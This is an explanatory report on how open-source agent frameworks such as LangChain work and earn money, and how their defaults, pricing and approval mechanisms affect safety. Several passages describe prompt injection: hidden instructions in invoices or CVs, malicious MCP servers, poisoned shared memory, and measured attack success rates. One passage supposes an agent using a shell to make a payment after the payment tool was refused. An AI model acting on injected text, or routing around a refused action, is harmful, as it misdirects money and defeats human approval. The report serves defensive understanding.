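# How Open-Source Agent Frameworks Earn Money, and What That Means for Safety

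## What an agent framework does and how free software can earn money

An agent framework is reusable software that connects a language model to tools, memory and control logic, so developers can build agents without writing that code themselves. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program in which the model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it stops. Its actions can include running code, editing files or sending email. Two of the best-known frameworks, LangChain and AutoGPT, appeared within months of ChatGPT's launch. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) recalls publishing the first version of LangChain as a side project in the autumn of 2022. AutoGPT followed on 30 March 2023, according to Belcic's IBM explainer, *What is AutoGPT?*. Both were free to download, as are most of their successors.

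Most of the popular frameworks are now backed by companies, which have to pay their programmers with money earned from something other than the download. These companies also choose an agent's default settings, so the way they earn money can affect safety. For example, a company that sells monitoring has a reason to record every run, while one that needs to add users quickly has a reason to leave out anything that slows newcomers down.

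Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, developers fix the sequence of steps in code, and the language model only does the work within each step. An invoice workflow, for example, always reads, compares and reports, in that order. An invoice agent can use any of its tools in any order, which makes it more useful for unpredictable tasks but harder to vouch for in advance.

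### The agent loop

Agent frameworks differ a good deal on the surface, but they run much the same short program underneath, the agent loop:

```
messages = [developer's instructions, user's request]
repeat:
    reply = model(messages, tool descriptions)
    add reply to messages
    if reply contains no tool calls:
        return reply                  # the final answer
    for each tool call in reply:
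        if a rule or a person refuses it:
            result = "refused"
        else:
            result = run the tool
        add result to messages
    if the run has reached its limit:
        stop
```

In *Agent loop*, GitHub calls the code that drives its own agent loop "purely mechanical". The code runs the tools the model requests and calls the model again, and the model determines when the work is finished.

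A tool call is a structured request that the framework turns into an action. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the exchange. The developer's program sends the model a prompt, along with the name, purpose and arguments of each tool. To call a tool, the model replies with the tool's name and arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The program, not the model, then runs the matching code and sends back the output with an identifier that links it to the call.

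Suppose a clerk at a small firm asks an agent to check invoice 4471 against the firm's purchase order, schedule payment if they match, and email the supplier if they don't. The developer has given the agent four tools: `read_invoice`, `find_order`, `schedule_payment` and `send_email`.

| Step | What the model writes | What the framework executes | What returns to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to `read_invoice` with the number 4471 | Opens the PDF and extracts its text | 40 boxes of paper at £46, total £1,840, order 208 |
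| 2 | A call to `find_order` with the number 208 | Queries the purchasing database | 40 boxes of paper at £42, total £1,680 |
| 3 | A call to `send_email` with the supplier's address and a note about the £160 difference | Sends the message through the firm's mail server | Confirmation that the message went out |
| 4 | A final answer: the invoice is £160 too high, and payment is on hold | Nothing, since the reply contains no tool call | Nothing; the clerk reads the answer |

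At every step, the framework sends the model the whole history again, including the tool descriptions, the request, the earlier calls and their results. Resending it costs money because model companies charge by the token (a word or a piece of one), and OpenAI counts tool descriptions as input. The text of the supplier's PDF is therefore still in the model's input when it writes the email. Failures go into the history too. Strands Agents, an open-source framework from Amazon, returns a tool's error message to the model instead of ending the run, so the model can try something else.

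### Prompt injection

The supplier wrote the text that came back in step 1. If the PDF contains a line in tiny print telling the reader to pay at once into a new account, the model may act on it. This is called prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or message that the model wrongly treats as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application.

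David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, bases his argument on a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this completely because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model instead receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so training and filters can make it less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's text but may never rule it out. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher, made the same point at a 2026 conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

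Tools make prompt injection more dangerous. An agent that falls for an injected instruction acts on it, for example by making a payment, whereas a chatbot only gives a bad answer that a person may or may not believe. David C estimates the potential damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

The best public measurements of how often indirect prompt injection succeeds come from a contest reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Members of the public attacked 13 models in 41 simulated tasks. An attack normally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini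 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so the researchers treat these figures as an upper bound on the success rate of a single attempt, not as a measure of how often attacks occur in the world.

A real attacker can try more than once, though, and the chance of success depends heavily on the software around the model. VentureBeat compared results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the same model operated a graphical desktop without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one attempt had succeeded reached 78.6% by the 200th.

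Models have improved since. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The article also reports that attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. Meanwhile, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) found that criminals were building tools for these attacks by August. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists unintended financial transactions among the harms in the contest's recurring rounds. A 2% rate is a large improvement, but it is still a risk for a firm that opens thousands of strangers' invoices a month.

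### The Model Context Protocol

Agents increasingly get their tools from third parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. AI applications use it to discover and call outside tools. Before MCP, a developer who wanted to link an agent to an accounting package had to write a connector for that particular pair. Now the accounting company, or a volunteer, can publish an MCP server, a program that lists its tools, describes each one in ordinary language and carries out the calls. Any application that supports the standard can request the list and pass it to the model. Some servers run on the vendor's machines. Others run on the user's own computer, often with all of that user's permissions, so installing one means running a stranger's code. Tool descriptions and results both enter the model's history, and a malicious server can inject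 instructions through either.

### Six design choices

Since the loop is nearly the same in every framework, frameworks shape an agent's autonomy mainly through six choices: which tools are on by default, where code runs, whose credentials the agent holds, when a person must approve, when the loop stops, and what the framework records. Developers can usually change all six, but many never do, so the default settings often determine how the agent behaves.

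An agent can do only what its tools allow. Developers supply the tools for LangChain's basic agent. Anthropic's Agent SDK (a software development kit, in effect a framework), described in *How the agent loop works*, comes with tools for editing files, running shell commands and fetching web pages. With a shell, the invoice agent could write a script to check a year of invoices, but it could just as easily delete them. The arguments a tool takes matter too. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values the program already has. This advice is about reliability, but it also improves security. If `schedule_payment` takes only an invoice number, and ordinary code looks up the bank account in the firm's own records, text in a PDF cannot redirect the money.

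If a script the agent writes runs on the clerk's laptop, it can read every file the clerk can open, including saved passwords. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent's code can reach. If the sandbox holds only copies of the invoices, even a harmful script can do little more than damage those copies. Anthropic tells developers to use its most permissive mode only in isolated environments like this. However, a sandbox can't prevent a wrong payment, because the payment tool has to reach the bank.

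The payment tool also has to run under someone's authority. The quickest way to build the invoice agent is to give it the clerk's logins, but then it can do whatever the clerk can do. A separate account that reads orders and pays known suppliers up to £2,000 would have handled the same invoice. David C recommends a stricter rule, taken from a public exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Suppliers can't schedule their own payments, so under this rule an agent that has just read a supplier's PDF can't schedule them either. One part of the system would have to read the invoice, and another, which never sees the free text, would have to pay it. This separation takes extra work and gives up some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

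An approval step pauses the agent until a person allows, edits or refuses an action. In the default mode of Anthropic's SDK, a call to a tool that the developer has not pre-approved goes to the developer's approval function, and the SDK refuses the call if there isn't one. Other modes let a second model decide or run the tool without asking. LangChain provides approval as an add-on. If only payments need approval, the clerk sees one request per invoice and can compare the amount with the order. The clerk will probably stop reading the requests by the end of the week if every action needs approval, including each file the agent opens.

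How well approval works in practice depends on two details. The first is that the software has to store the half-finished run until the clerk answers, since OpenAI's *Running agents* tells developers to treat an approval as a paused run that later resumes from the same state. The second is that a refusal doesn't end the run. Anthropic's SDK sends the model a rejection message, and the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the agent also has a shell and the bank's password, refusing the payment tool protects much less than it seems to, because the agent could try to make the payment through the shell.

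Defaults for stopping vary more widely than any others here. AI SDK's *Loop Control*, the guide to a free library from the hosting company Vercel, gives a limit of 20 steps for one type of agent and none for another. LangChain's limit is 9,999 steps. Anthropic sets no default limit on steps or spending, though it recommends a budget for agents in real use. The invoice run takes four steps, so it finishes under all of these defaults. If the purchasing database is down and the model keeps retrying, the clerk's firm pays for 20 model calls under one default and possibly thousands under another. Step limits protect against runaway bills but do very little to prevent a single bad payment, which takes one step. Strands Agents even lets tools the model has already requested finish before it checks the limit.

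Finally, frameworks differ in what they record. A trace is the stored record of one agent run, including its model calls, tool calls, costs and results. Without a trace, the clerk has only the agent's last message, and an attack in the Gray Swan contest usually had to leave that message looking innocent to succeed. According to OpenAI's *Tracing*, traces are on by default and appear in the company's dashboard. David C wants logs detailed enough to show failed tool calls, since an attacker will often need several tries. A trace of the invoice run also contains prices and bank details, so it needs protecting too. Traces help only if someone examines them, and Dziemian and colleagues note that the logs are often too long for a person to inspect effectively.

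### Three kinds of failure

When the invoice agent sends money to the wrong place, the fault may be in the framework, the application or the model, and a different party has to fix each.

A flaw in the framework is an error in the shared code. For example, a file tool meant to open only the invoice folder might open any file. The most serious flaws allow remote code execution, which lets an outsider run their own code on someone else's machine. Maintainers fix such flaws by releasing a new version, and each flaw usually gets a CVE, a uniquely numbered entry in the public register of known software flaws. Every application on the old version stays exposed until its operator updates it.

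An application can be unsafe even when its framework is sound. Here the developer gave the agent the clerk's full banking rights and required no approval. The framework worked as configured, and only that developer can fix the problem.

A model can also make a bad decision when the code and settings around it are sound. It might misread £1,680 as £1,860, or follow instructions in the tiny print. Better training makes such mistakes less frequent, and the code and settings determine how much harm each one does. Software catches only the most obvious mistakes. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* lists one error type for malformed or unexpected model output and another for the developer's own mistakes, but a well-formed request to pay the wrong supplier triggers neither.

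Unsafe defaults fall between the framework and the application, so it is disputed who is responsible for them. Maintainers can argue that the developer should have changed the setting, and developers can answer that they never knew it existed. Anthropic, which builds frameworks itself, partly supports the developers in *Building effective agents*, where it says that wrong assumptions about what happens beneath a framework are a common source of customer error. The CVE register doesn't settle the dispute, because it covers flaws in shared code fairly well but leaves out most unsafe applications. A framework with few entries may still lead to many accidents.

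### Who pays for a free framework

Software that is free to download may be open-source or source-available. An open-source licence, as defined by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for any purpose, including to compete with its author. A source-available licence lets people read and use the code but forbids some uses, usually competing with the owner.

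In the open-core business model, a vendor gives away an open-source base and sells additional features or services. Most paying customers are larger organisations that want what their security and legal departments require, such as company-wide login, control over who may run which agent, and audit logs. These are often safety features, but a vendor that puts them all in the free edition has less to sell.

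Hosting means that the vendor runs the software for paying customers who don't want to look after servers. Other users run it on their own machines, which is called self-hosting. LangChain's documentation gives a small example of what customers pay for. The company's commercial platform, LangSmith, includes the storage that lets an agent resume a conversation, which developers elsewhere must add themselves. One security benefit of hosting is that the vendor can fix every hosted copy in an afternoon, which it can't do for self-hosted copies.

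Usage fees rise with each run, token or stored trace. The developers and businesses that pay them want finished work at a predictable price. The fees don't always go to the framework's maintainers. Belcic points out that AutoGPT's early users downloaded it free but needed a paid OpenAI account, so OpenAI earned revenue from long runs. Whoever collects the fee earns more when an agent keeps running, while the customer wants it to finish as soon as it can.

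A company that offers support contracts is selling its staff's time. Customers that depend on the free software pay for quick answers, help with installation, and security fixes for old versions they can't easily replace. Red Hat built a large business this way on the Linux operating system. These customers ask for maintenance more directly than any other group that pays.

A source-available licence earns nothing by itself, but it protects another source of income, typically hosting, by forbidding rivals from selling the same code as a service. Some owners also sell exceptions to companies that want to do what the standard licence forbids. AutoGPT's newer platform uses a licence of this type, PolyForm Shield.

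A framework can also promote another product. Model companies and cloud companies give agent software away because agents use models and servers, which their customers pay for. OpenAI's SDK, for instance, uses an OpenAI model unless the developer names another provider. The customer wants an agent that works on the first afternoon, and so does the company, because any obstacle before the first model call, such as an approval step, delays a sale. However, a large company also risks its reputation if its free software causes a public accident, and it can afford a security team.

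Some companies that make frameworks never need to turn a profit, because another company buys them. The buyer may want the engineers, the users or a product it lacks. Until then, investors cover the costs. They want growth, which for free software mostly means downloads and well-known users. After an acquisition, the new owner decides how much maintenance the free version receives.

Sponsorship is the loosest arrangement. Companies, foundations and individuals give money, computing credits or staff time because they rely on the project or want to be publicly associated with it. Sponsors rarely get a contract, so the project usually has no obligation to deliver a security fix to them by a given date.

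## LangChain's business: free libraries and a paid platform

LangChain gives away three libraries for building agents and sells a platform, LangSmith, for running and monitoring them. We can use its prices to test the common worry that open-core companies leave non-paying users less protected by charging for safety features.

### From a side project to a $3 billion valuation

Harrison Chase released the first version of LangChain, a Python package of about 800 lines, in October 2022 while working as an engineer at the start-up Robust Intelligence. *Early AI darling LangChain is now a unicorn* (Goldman, 2025) attributes the package's popularity to early models' inability to search the web or query a database by themselves. Chase and Ankush Gola founded a company in February 2023, and the investment firm Benchmark led a $10 million seed round that April, when the company's only product was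 its free library.

The company built its next two products to address problems developers had with the first. Their applications kept failing because the model had received the wrong information, and they had no easy way to see what it had received. LangSmith, which entered a closed beta in July 2023, let them inspect that information. Developers also complained that LangChain hid its prompts and was difficult to customise. Chase concedes that the original library traded power for ease of use. LangGraph, a second free library, gave developers control over each step and let an agent pause for human input. It came out in January 2024, according to the timeline in MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026). LangSmith left beta a month later, when the company also announced its second funding round.

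| Date | Round | Lead investor | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Seed | Benchmark | $10 million | – |
| February 2024 | Series A | Sequoia Capital | $25 million | $200 million |
| October 2025 | Series B | IVP | $125 million | $1.25 billion |
| November 2026 | Series C | CapitalG | $300 million | $3 billion |

The four rounds total $460 million, the figure LangChain (2026) gave when it announced the latest one on 13 November. CapitalG is a growth fund owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to the announcement, more than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith, including Nvidia, Toyota and Salesforce. Clay uses it to monitor hundreds of millions of agent runs a month. Another customer, Workday, reportedly cut the time it needs to deploy a new agent from five months to less than a day, though Workday's venture fund owns a stake in LangChain.

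The 7,000 figure does not clearly show how fast the business has grown. When LangSmith left beta, Sequoia Capital reported that more than 5,000 companies were using it every month, and LangChain did not start billing those early users until July 2024. The newer figure also counts organisations that use the platform, some of which may not pay for it. Use per customer has probably grown much faster, since LangChain (2025) reported that monthly trace volume had risen twelvefold in a year.

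LangChain does not publish its revenue. Goldman cites a TechCrunch report from July 2025 that put it at $12 million to $16 million a year. A company spokesperson called that range "low for where we are today" and said LangChain was not profitable. Even at the top of the range, the Series B valuation was 78 times annual revenue. Nexithon Technologies' *LangChain Raised $300M at a $3B Valuation* (2026) notes that revenue was still undisclosed at the Series C, and that monthly downloads had reached 350 million, up from about 90 million a year earlier. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since automated systems often fetch a fresh copy each time they rebuild an application.

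Costs are easier to estimate. Dina (2026), in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation*, reports 435 full-time staff and a plan to reach 850 by the end of 2027. Sixty of the current staff are engineers and architects who work directly with customers. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, which is only a guess, the current staff cost $87 million a year. Unless revenue has grown more than fivefold since mid-2025, investors are still paying part of the wages.

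### What is free and what LangSmith adds

The free libraries carry the MIT licence, a common open-source licence. *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (Deutscher, 2026) describes what each one does. LangChain connects a model to tools and instructions. LangGraph joins several agents into one workflow and can require a person to approve sensitive actions. Deep Agents is for longer tasks and adds a planning tool, a virtual file system and the ability to start subordinate agents. A developer could use these libraries to build the whole invoice agent from the previous section, including approval for payments, and run it on the firm's own server without paying LangChain. The firm would still pay a model company for tokens.

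LangSmith is closed-source. It also works with agents built on rival frameworks, so LangChain can earn money from developers who never touch its libraries. Its oldest part stores traces and evaluates them. An evaluator is a piece of code or a second model that scores a run, for instance by checking whether the amount in the agent's email matches the amount on the invoice. Around this, LangChain's *Pricing* lists five other products:

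- **Agent Server** hosts the agent, saves its state and starts it on a schedule.
- **Sandboxes** run the code that an agent writes.
- **LLM Gateway** passes requests from agents to model companies. It can cap spending, switch to a backup model when one fails, and remove personal data and passwords from what the agent sends.
- **Fleet** lets people who don't program create an agent by describing the job in ordinary language.
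- **Engine** reads stored traces, groups similar failures, looks for the cause and proposes changes to the prompt or code.

The prices of Fleet and Engine include the cost of the models they use. LangChain buys tokens from model companies and resells them as part of each service, so it earns a usage fee much as those companies do.

### A monthly bill

LangSmith has three plans. Developer is free for one person and includes 5,000 traces a month. Plus costs $39 a month for each person with an account and includes 10,000 traces for the whole organisation. LangChain negotiates the price of Enterprise with each customer. Usage beyond the allowances costs extra on every plan.

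LangChain's basic price for storing traces has risen since December 2024, when it charged $0.50 per 1,000 traces kept for 14 days and another $4.50 to keep them for 400 days. By June 2026 the basic rate was $2.50, with another $2.50 for the longer period, according to *LangSmith pricing at a glance* (2026), a guide on another vendor's blog. Langfuse, which sells a rival monitoring platform, checked LangChain's prices in November 2026 and listed $5 per 1,000 traces, plus $2.50 for longer storage. That storage now lasts at most 180 days on LangChain's cloud. Langfuse has a reason to make LangSmith look expensive, but the prices it quotes for seats and automatic scoring match those on LangChain's own page.

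If Langfuse is right, the basic price of recording a run has risen tenfold in two years. That increase is hard to reconcile with LangChain's *Usage and billing*, which states that the company wants to charge ten times less for traces that nobody is likely to look at again. The 2024 prices did that, but a short-lived trace now costs two-thirds as much as one kept for six months.

Suppose the invoice firm has grown. Five employees have LangSmith accounts, and the agent handles 30,000 invoices a month, producing one trace for each. The firm scores every run with LangChain's ready-made evaluator for likely errors, and the agent uses a sandbox with one processor core and 2 GiB of memory for ten seconds per invoice.

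| Item | Monthly use | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 5 at $39 | $195 |
| Traces | 30,000, less 10,000 included | $100 |
| Longer storage | 30,000 traces | $75 |
| Agent server | One small server, included in the plan | $0 |
| Sandboxes | 83 hours, within the $8 allowance | $0 |
| Automatic scoring | 30,000 runs at 1.5 cents | $450 |
| Engine | 120 runs at about $7 to $45 | $840 to $5,400 |
| **Total** | | **$1,660 to $6,220** |

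Without Engine and scoring, the firm would pay $370. Engine is so expensive because it runs every six hours, or 120 times in a 30-day month. LangChain estimates the price of each run from the number of traces, the complexity of the agent and the problems Engine finds. A firm with 250 invoices between runs would probably pay nearer the bottom of the range. An administrator can also turn Engine off.

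Most of the bill is therefore for examining what the agent did, and only a small part is for recording it. LangChain earns more when customers check their agents more thoroughly, which is a healthier incentive than earning more when agents run longer. But customers who need to save money will look to cut the checks first. Recording is also expensive for very large customers. At the list price, 100 million traces cost $500,000, so a company without a negotiated discount would be tempted to record only a sample of its runs, which could easily miss a rare attack.

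Customers who cap their spending can also lose checks unintentionally. By default, a new evaluator moves every trace it scores into longer storage, which incurs the extra charge. A customer can set a monthly limit on the number of traces in longer storage, but once the limit is reached, LangSmith blocks any evaluator that would add another. If the invoice firm set its limit at 10,000, its scoring would stop after ten days, but the agent would keep paying suppliers for the remaining twenty. If the firm knows about this default, it can avoid the problem by turning off longer storage for that evaluator.

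### Safety controls by plan

The worry about paid safety features is easier to judge one control at a time.

| Control | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| Approval steps | Everyone, in the free library |
| Sandboxes | All plans, with $8 of free use a month; Developer allows ten sandboxes |
| Traces | All plans, with 5,000 free on Developer and 10,000 included in Plus |
| Spending and rate limits on model calls | Plus and Enterprise |
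| Engine | Plus and Enterprise, at extra cost |
| Data-protection controls at the gateway | Enterprise, on request |
| Role-based access control | Enterprise |
| Login through the company's own system | Enterprise; other plans use Google or GitHub accounts |
| LangSmith on the customer's own servers | Enterprise |

The approval step is the control most likely to stop a bad payment, and it is free. LangChain (2025) lists support for it among LangGraph's features, and Deutscher's account is consistent with this. Two other strong protections from the previous section also cost nothing: a payment tool that looks up the bank account in the firm's own records, and a separate login with narrow rights. Both depend on how the developer writes the application. A free user who knows what to do can build an agent as hard to misuse as a paying customer's.

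Most of the controls that LangChain reserves for Enterprise govern what people can do. Role-based access control lets a company decide which employees may see or change which agents and traces. A developer working alone has no use for it, but its absence is a weakness for a team of twenty on the Plus plan, because traces of the invoice agent contain suppliers' bank details and the team has no fine-grained way to restrict who reads them. The worry is best founded for organisations that are big enough to need internal controls but too small to negotiate an Enterprise contract.

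The team could instead use Langfuse, a monitoring platform published under the MIT licence. Its free version includes tracing, evaluation, company login and roles that apply across an organisation, but the team would have to run and update the server itself. Langfuse also charges for some controls, such as roles that differ from project to project, though its split between free and paid features differs from LangChain's. This competition limits how much protection LangChain can hold back, because a customer who finds LangSmith too expensive can send the same traces elsewhere.

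Free users of LangSmith are most exposed when something goes wrong. On the Developer plan, LangSmith accepts 5,000 traces a month until the user adds a payment card. If an agent processed 1,000 invoices a day, recording would stop on the fifth day of the month. LangChain's November 2025 *Terms of Service* offers free access "as is", with no duty to provide support, and bars all customers from uses where a failure could cause death, injury or environmental damage. In May 2026, LangChain's *Questions and Answers* limited support on the paid Plus plan to questions about LangSmith. Only Enterprise customers could get help from the company's staff with LangChain itself, the code that runs the agent.

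LangChain's free Developer plan is safer than its paid Plus plan in one respect, because a badly set-up agent will stop sooner. When a Developer account uses up its monthly allowance for Fleet, new runs pause until the next month, whereas on Plus they continue and LangChain bills for them.

Customers on the cheaper plans may also be giving up some control of their data, though the evidence conflicts. Langfuse reports that from 1 December 2026 LangChain may use traces from self-serve plans to train models unless the customer opts out, and that Enterprise contracts exclude this. LangChain still stated on its price page in December that it does not train on customers' data, and it made the same promise in its 2025 terms. Langfuse is a competitor, but its claim includes a specific date and an opt-out setting, so a customer with bank details in its traces would be wise to check.

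The paid platform probably makes LangChain's free libraries better. The company's own programmers built LangGraph, including its approval steps, and released it for free under a licence that lets competitors use it. The libraries also need people to fix the security flaws that researchers find, and volunteers can rarely do this on demand. When Chase announced the Series B, he listed growing the company's open-source contributions among its purposes.

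It is unclear how much of the cost of the free libraries LangSmith's revenue covers. LangChain was losing money in October 2025, so investors were covering some of the cost, and the company has not published how much it spends on the free code. Dina reports that the Series C money will go into LangSmith. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, sees a risk that many developers will use only the free framework and too few will become paying customers to fund its maintenance. If that happened, LangChain could spend less on the libraries or put more of its new features into LangSmith. Either would hurt free users, but so far the most important control has remained in the free libraries.

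The bigger problem for free users is that LangChain's basic agent has no approval step until a developer adds one. Paying customers who don't add one face the same risk, because buying LangSmith does not change the library's default. Chase said the original library's faults came from building it to get people started quickly, and that probably explains this default too.

### What an approval costs

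Even a free approval step could cost money to use if the vendor charges each time an agent pauses, as LangChain did until October 2026. According to LangChain's *Questions and Answers*, its hosting service charged half a cent for each agent run and counted a run that stopped for a person's decision as a second run when it resumed. Approval therefore doubled the hosting fee for that task.

For the invoice firm, approving all 30,000 payments would have added $150 a month, a noticeable part of its LangSmith bill but little compared with the approver's wages. If a clerk who earns $20 an hour takes 30 seconds to compare each amount with the order, the approvals take 250 hours a month and cost $5,000 in wages. The fee adds 3% to that at any volume, since both costs rise with the number of approvals. The fee for each approval is half a cent, which the clerk earns in just under one second, so it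 could have mattered only where a person approved actions almost instantly, and approval that quick offers little protection.

The fee also gave LangChain no reason to discourage approval, because the company earned more when agents paused for it. Any pressure to skip approval would have come from customers trying to reduce their bills.

LangChain's *Manage billing in your account* records that existing customers moved to a different billing system on 1 October 2026. LangChain now charges for the processor time and memory that a server reserves, however many runs it handles. A Dedicated server is always on, so an approval normally adds nothing to its cost. A Serverless one shuts down after a period without requests and restarts when the next one arrives. LangChain does not charge for the shared database behind a Serverless server, so a run can wait there for a decision without adding to the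 bill.

The new system can make a rare, late approval more expensive than before. By default, a Serverless server shuts down only after a week without requests. If a manager returns from holiday and approves a single payment after the shutdown, the server restarts and runs for another week. With one processor core and 2 GiB of memory, that week costs about $14, compared with half a cent under the old rules. The manager's firm can reduce the idle period to one hour, which lowers the cost to about 9 cents, and the small server included in the Plus plan costs nothing in either case. Approvals for a busy agent add almost nothing to the bill because its server is already running.

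The $5,000 in wages gives a firm a financial reason to avoid approval, and neither system adds much to that reason. The firm can reduce this expense only by asking the clerk about fewer payments, for example only those above a certain amount or to a supplier it has not paid before.

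## LangChain's design: what its libraries let an agent do, and the flaws found in them

LangChain's three free libraries build on one another. LangGraph, the lowest, runs a program as a series of steps and can save its progress between them. LangChain's basic agent runs on LangGraph and adds little beyond the agent loop. Deep Agents, which LangChain describes as the more opinionated of the two agents, is built on the basic one. How much an agent is free to do by default depends a good deal on which library the developer starts from.

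| | LangGraph | Basic LangChain agent | Deep Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in tools | None | None | Files, subordinate agents, and a shell that works only once the developer gives it somewhere to run |
| Where files and code live | Wherever the developer's code puts them | Same | Files in the agent's own memory, not on disk |
| Credentials | Whatever the developer supplies | Same | Same |
| Approval steps | None until the developer adds them | Same | Same |
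| Step limit | 25 | 9,999 | 10,000 in the JavaScript version |
| Saved progress | None until the developer connects storage | Same | Same |
| Traces | The developer sets them up, usually in LangSmith | Same | Same |

LangGraph has by far the strictest step limit. LangChain's *Graph API overview* explains that the limit counts "super-steps", so tools that run in parallel count as one. The invoice run from the first section takes seven super-steps, four for model calls and three for rounds of tools. A simple agent can make 13 model calls before LangGraph stops it with an error. With the limit of 10,000 mentioned in the forum thread *How much can I customize LLM calls in createDeepAgent()?*, it can make about 5,000. At five cents a call, one stuck invoice could cost the firm $250.

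The looser limits make sense for long tasks, which would often fail at 25 steps. LangChain tells developers who hit the LangGraph limit to check for an infinite loop, or to raise the limit if the task is complex. Its example raises the limit to 1,000. Developers can also lower the limit for Deep Agents, but they have to know which setting to change. In *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?*, a user asked how to do this on LangChain's forum and waited a few days before someone referred them to LangGraph's own settings.

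Resuming from saved progress can also repeat actions. LangGraph saves only between steps, so a step that pauses for a person starts again from its beginning when the run resumes. If a single step emails the supplier and then asks the clerk to approve a payment, the supplier gets the email twice. LangChain warns about this and tells developers to write steps that are safe to repeat.

### Files, shells and sandboxes

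LangChain's *create_deep_agent* lists the tools that every deep agent gets: tools to list, read, write, edit and search files, a shell tool, and one that starts subordinate agents. Any tools a developer adds are in addition to these, and removing the built-in ones takes separate configuration. The default settings limit the risk. Files exist only in the agent's saved state for that conversation, so the agent can write notes without touching the disk, and the shell tool returns an error.

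The danger comes when the developer changes one setting to replace this virtual storage with a real disk. The agent then has the same access as a script on the clerk's laptop. LangChain warns that the agent's changes are permanent and advises against using real-disk storage for web servers.

A developer can name a root folder for the agent, such as the one that holds the firm's invoices, but the agent can still go outside it unless the developer also turns on an option called `virtual_mode`, which is off by default. LangChain states that the root folder provides no security without this option. The option's history may explain the default. In March 2026 John Kennedy of LangChain proposed a threat model for Deep Agents, a list of what could go wrong and who should prevent it. In the discussion of that draft, Kennedy's *docs* (2026), a reviewer remarked that the team hadn't really made virtual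 mode for security. Its purpose was to let an agent combine several kinds of storage.

Developers can also write rules about which files an agent may open. According to LangChain's *Permissions*, the library checks the rules in order, applies the first one that matches, and allows the action if none does. So if a rule that allows the whole workspace comes before one that protects the password file inside it, the library never reaches the protective rule. The rules also cover only the built-in file tools. If the invoice firm uses MCP to connect its agent to an accounting program that can read files itself, a rule against opening the payroll folder won't stop that program from reading the files there.

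One of the two ways to give a deep agent a working shell is to run commands directly on the developer's machine, with all of the developer's permissions. LangChain says never to use this option on shared or production systems and strongly recommends approval steps, but the option does not turn them on automatically. `virtual_mode` does not restrict shell commands, which can still open any path on the machine.

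The other way is a sandbox, and LangChain supplies a working shell tool with every one. File rules don't constrain that shell, so the developer has to decide what to put in the sandbox. Money does affect safety a little here, because a shell on one's own laptop is free and takes a minute to set up, while a hosted sandbox from LangSmith or a competitor costs money once the free allowance runs out. A developer can avoid the bill by running the agent in a container, a lightweight isolated environment, but has to set that up.

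Deep Agents can keep files between conversations in a permanent store. Unless the developer divides this store, everyone who uses the same assistant shares one set of files. If the firm offered its invoice agent to two clients, one client's agent could read notes from the other's invoices. The agent could also copy instructions from a malicious invoice into those notes and read them in a later run. LangChain tells developers to always divide the store before putting a multi-user agent into production.

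### How approval works and how it can fail

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how people approve an agent's tool calls. The developer lists the tools that need approval and connects storage for the paused run. A person can then approve, edit or reject a call, or type the answer if the call is a question for the user. Tools that are not on the list run without approval.

A developer can add a condition to this mechanism so that the agent pauses only for certain calls, which lets the invoice firm keep its wage bill down. But a badly chosen condition can cancel a reviewer's rejection. LangChain checks the condition again when the run resumes, and if it no longer holds, LangChain ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool.

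Suppose the condition is "ask about suppliers we have not paid before". An invoice for £1,900 arrives from a new supplier, and the agent pauses for a clerk's decision. Meanwhile, a colleague approves a different, genuine invoice from the same supplier. The clerk then rejects the £1,900 payment. When the agent resumes, the library checks the condition again. The firm has now paid this supplier, so the library makes the payment despite the rejection. LangChain documents this behaviour and tells developers to use a condition that always gives the same result for the same call. "More than £1,000" is safe, because the amount in the call won't change while the clerk decides.

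Several other mistakes could also lead to a wrong payment:

- **Mixed-up answers.** By default, the agent collects all the calls that need approval in one turn and expects the answers in the same order. If the firm's approval screen sorts payments by amount and returns the answers in that order, it could approve the wrong one.
- **Double payment.** A newer mode gives each call its own identifier, which prevents mix-ups. But if a program sends several answers together and one is invalid, the other tools can run while their requests still appear to be waiting. Answering them again runs them twice.
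- **A refusal that looks like success.** If the developer's program uses the "respond" option to turn down a payment, the model receives the clerk's message as a successful result. It may then tell the supplier that the money is on its way.

LangChain recommends the newer mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release.

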